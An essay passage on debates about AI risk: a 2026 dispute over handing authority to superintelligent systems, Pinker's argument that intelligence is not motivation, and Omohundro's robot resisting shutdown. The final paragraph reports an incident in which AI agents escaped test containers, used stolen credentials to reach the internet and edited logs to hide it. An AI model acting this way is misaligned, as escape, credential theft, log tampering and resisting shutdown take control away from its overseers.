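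In November the argument turned to whether people should deliberately give up some control. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters compared this to self-driving cars, arguing that it makes sense for people to drive less once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI argued for human control.

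Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he distinguished between machines governing people and machines doing more of people's work. He said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes, even if that is less efficient. The comparison with cars misses this point because citizens, unlike passengers, disagree about the goal, and a safety record cannot settle what a government should aim for.

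None of these arguments depends on whether the machines are conscious. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reported that Suleyman sided with Amodei about who should be in charge, two months after attacking Amodei's company over machine consciousness.

This dispute did not push consciousness out of the news either. *Is artificial intelligence conscious?* (Sandle, 2026) covered the philosopher Thomas Nagel's dismissal of conscious chatbots on 25 November, the same day Mills and Castro published their articles.

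### Competition and dismissal

Both questions therefore received a great deal of attention at the same time, which counts against the idea that they simply compete. However, this evidence comes from examples rather than a count, and coverage of AI as a whole had grown enormously. A newspaper that runs several AI stories a day has room for both subjects, while an editor in 1950 who wanted one article about computers might have had to choose.

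The no-will argument could mislead people even when there was plenty of room for discussion. Pinker made a careful version of it in a 2019 essay, five years after Searle's review of *Superintelligence*. He argued that fears of machines enslaving people confuse intelligence with motivation. Humans want to dominate rivals because they evolved by competing, but "being smart is not the same as wanting something". He is right that intelligence alone does not give a machine a wish for power, but Omohundro's chess robot would resist being switched off even without such a wish.

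Unlike Samuel, Pinker also discussed machines that follow a badly chosen goal. He thought the idea refuted itself, because people clever enough to build an all-powerful machine would not be foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it, and a machine clever enough to rewire brains would not misunderstand what they had asked for. But being smart is different from wanting something, as Pinker himself noted, so a machine can understand what people meant and still pursue the score they gave it.

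His point about testing is stronger, and the landing system is a good example of it. But testing a capable machine can itself be dangerous. Suleyman describes a 2026 incident in which about 1,200 AI agents escaped during a test. They were supposedly sealed in separate containers, and their objective was to get the highest possible score on a benchmark. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages, used stolen credentials to break out onto the internet, and edited their logs to hide what they had done.
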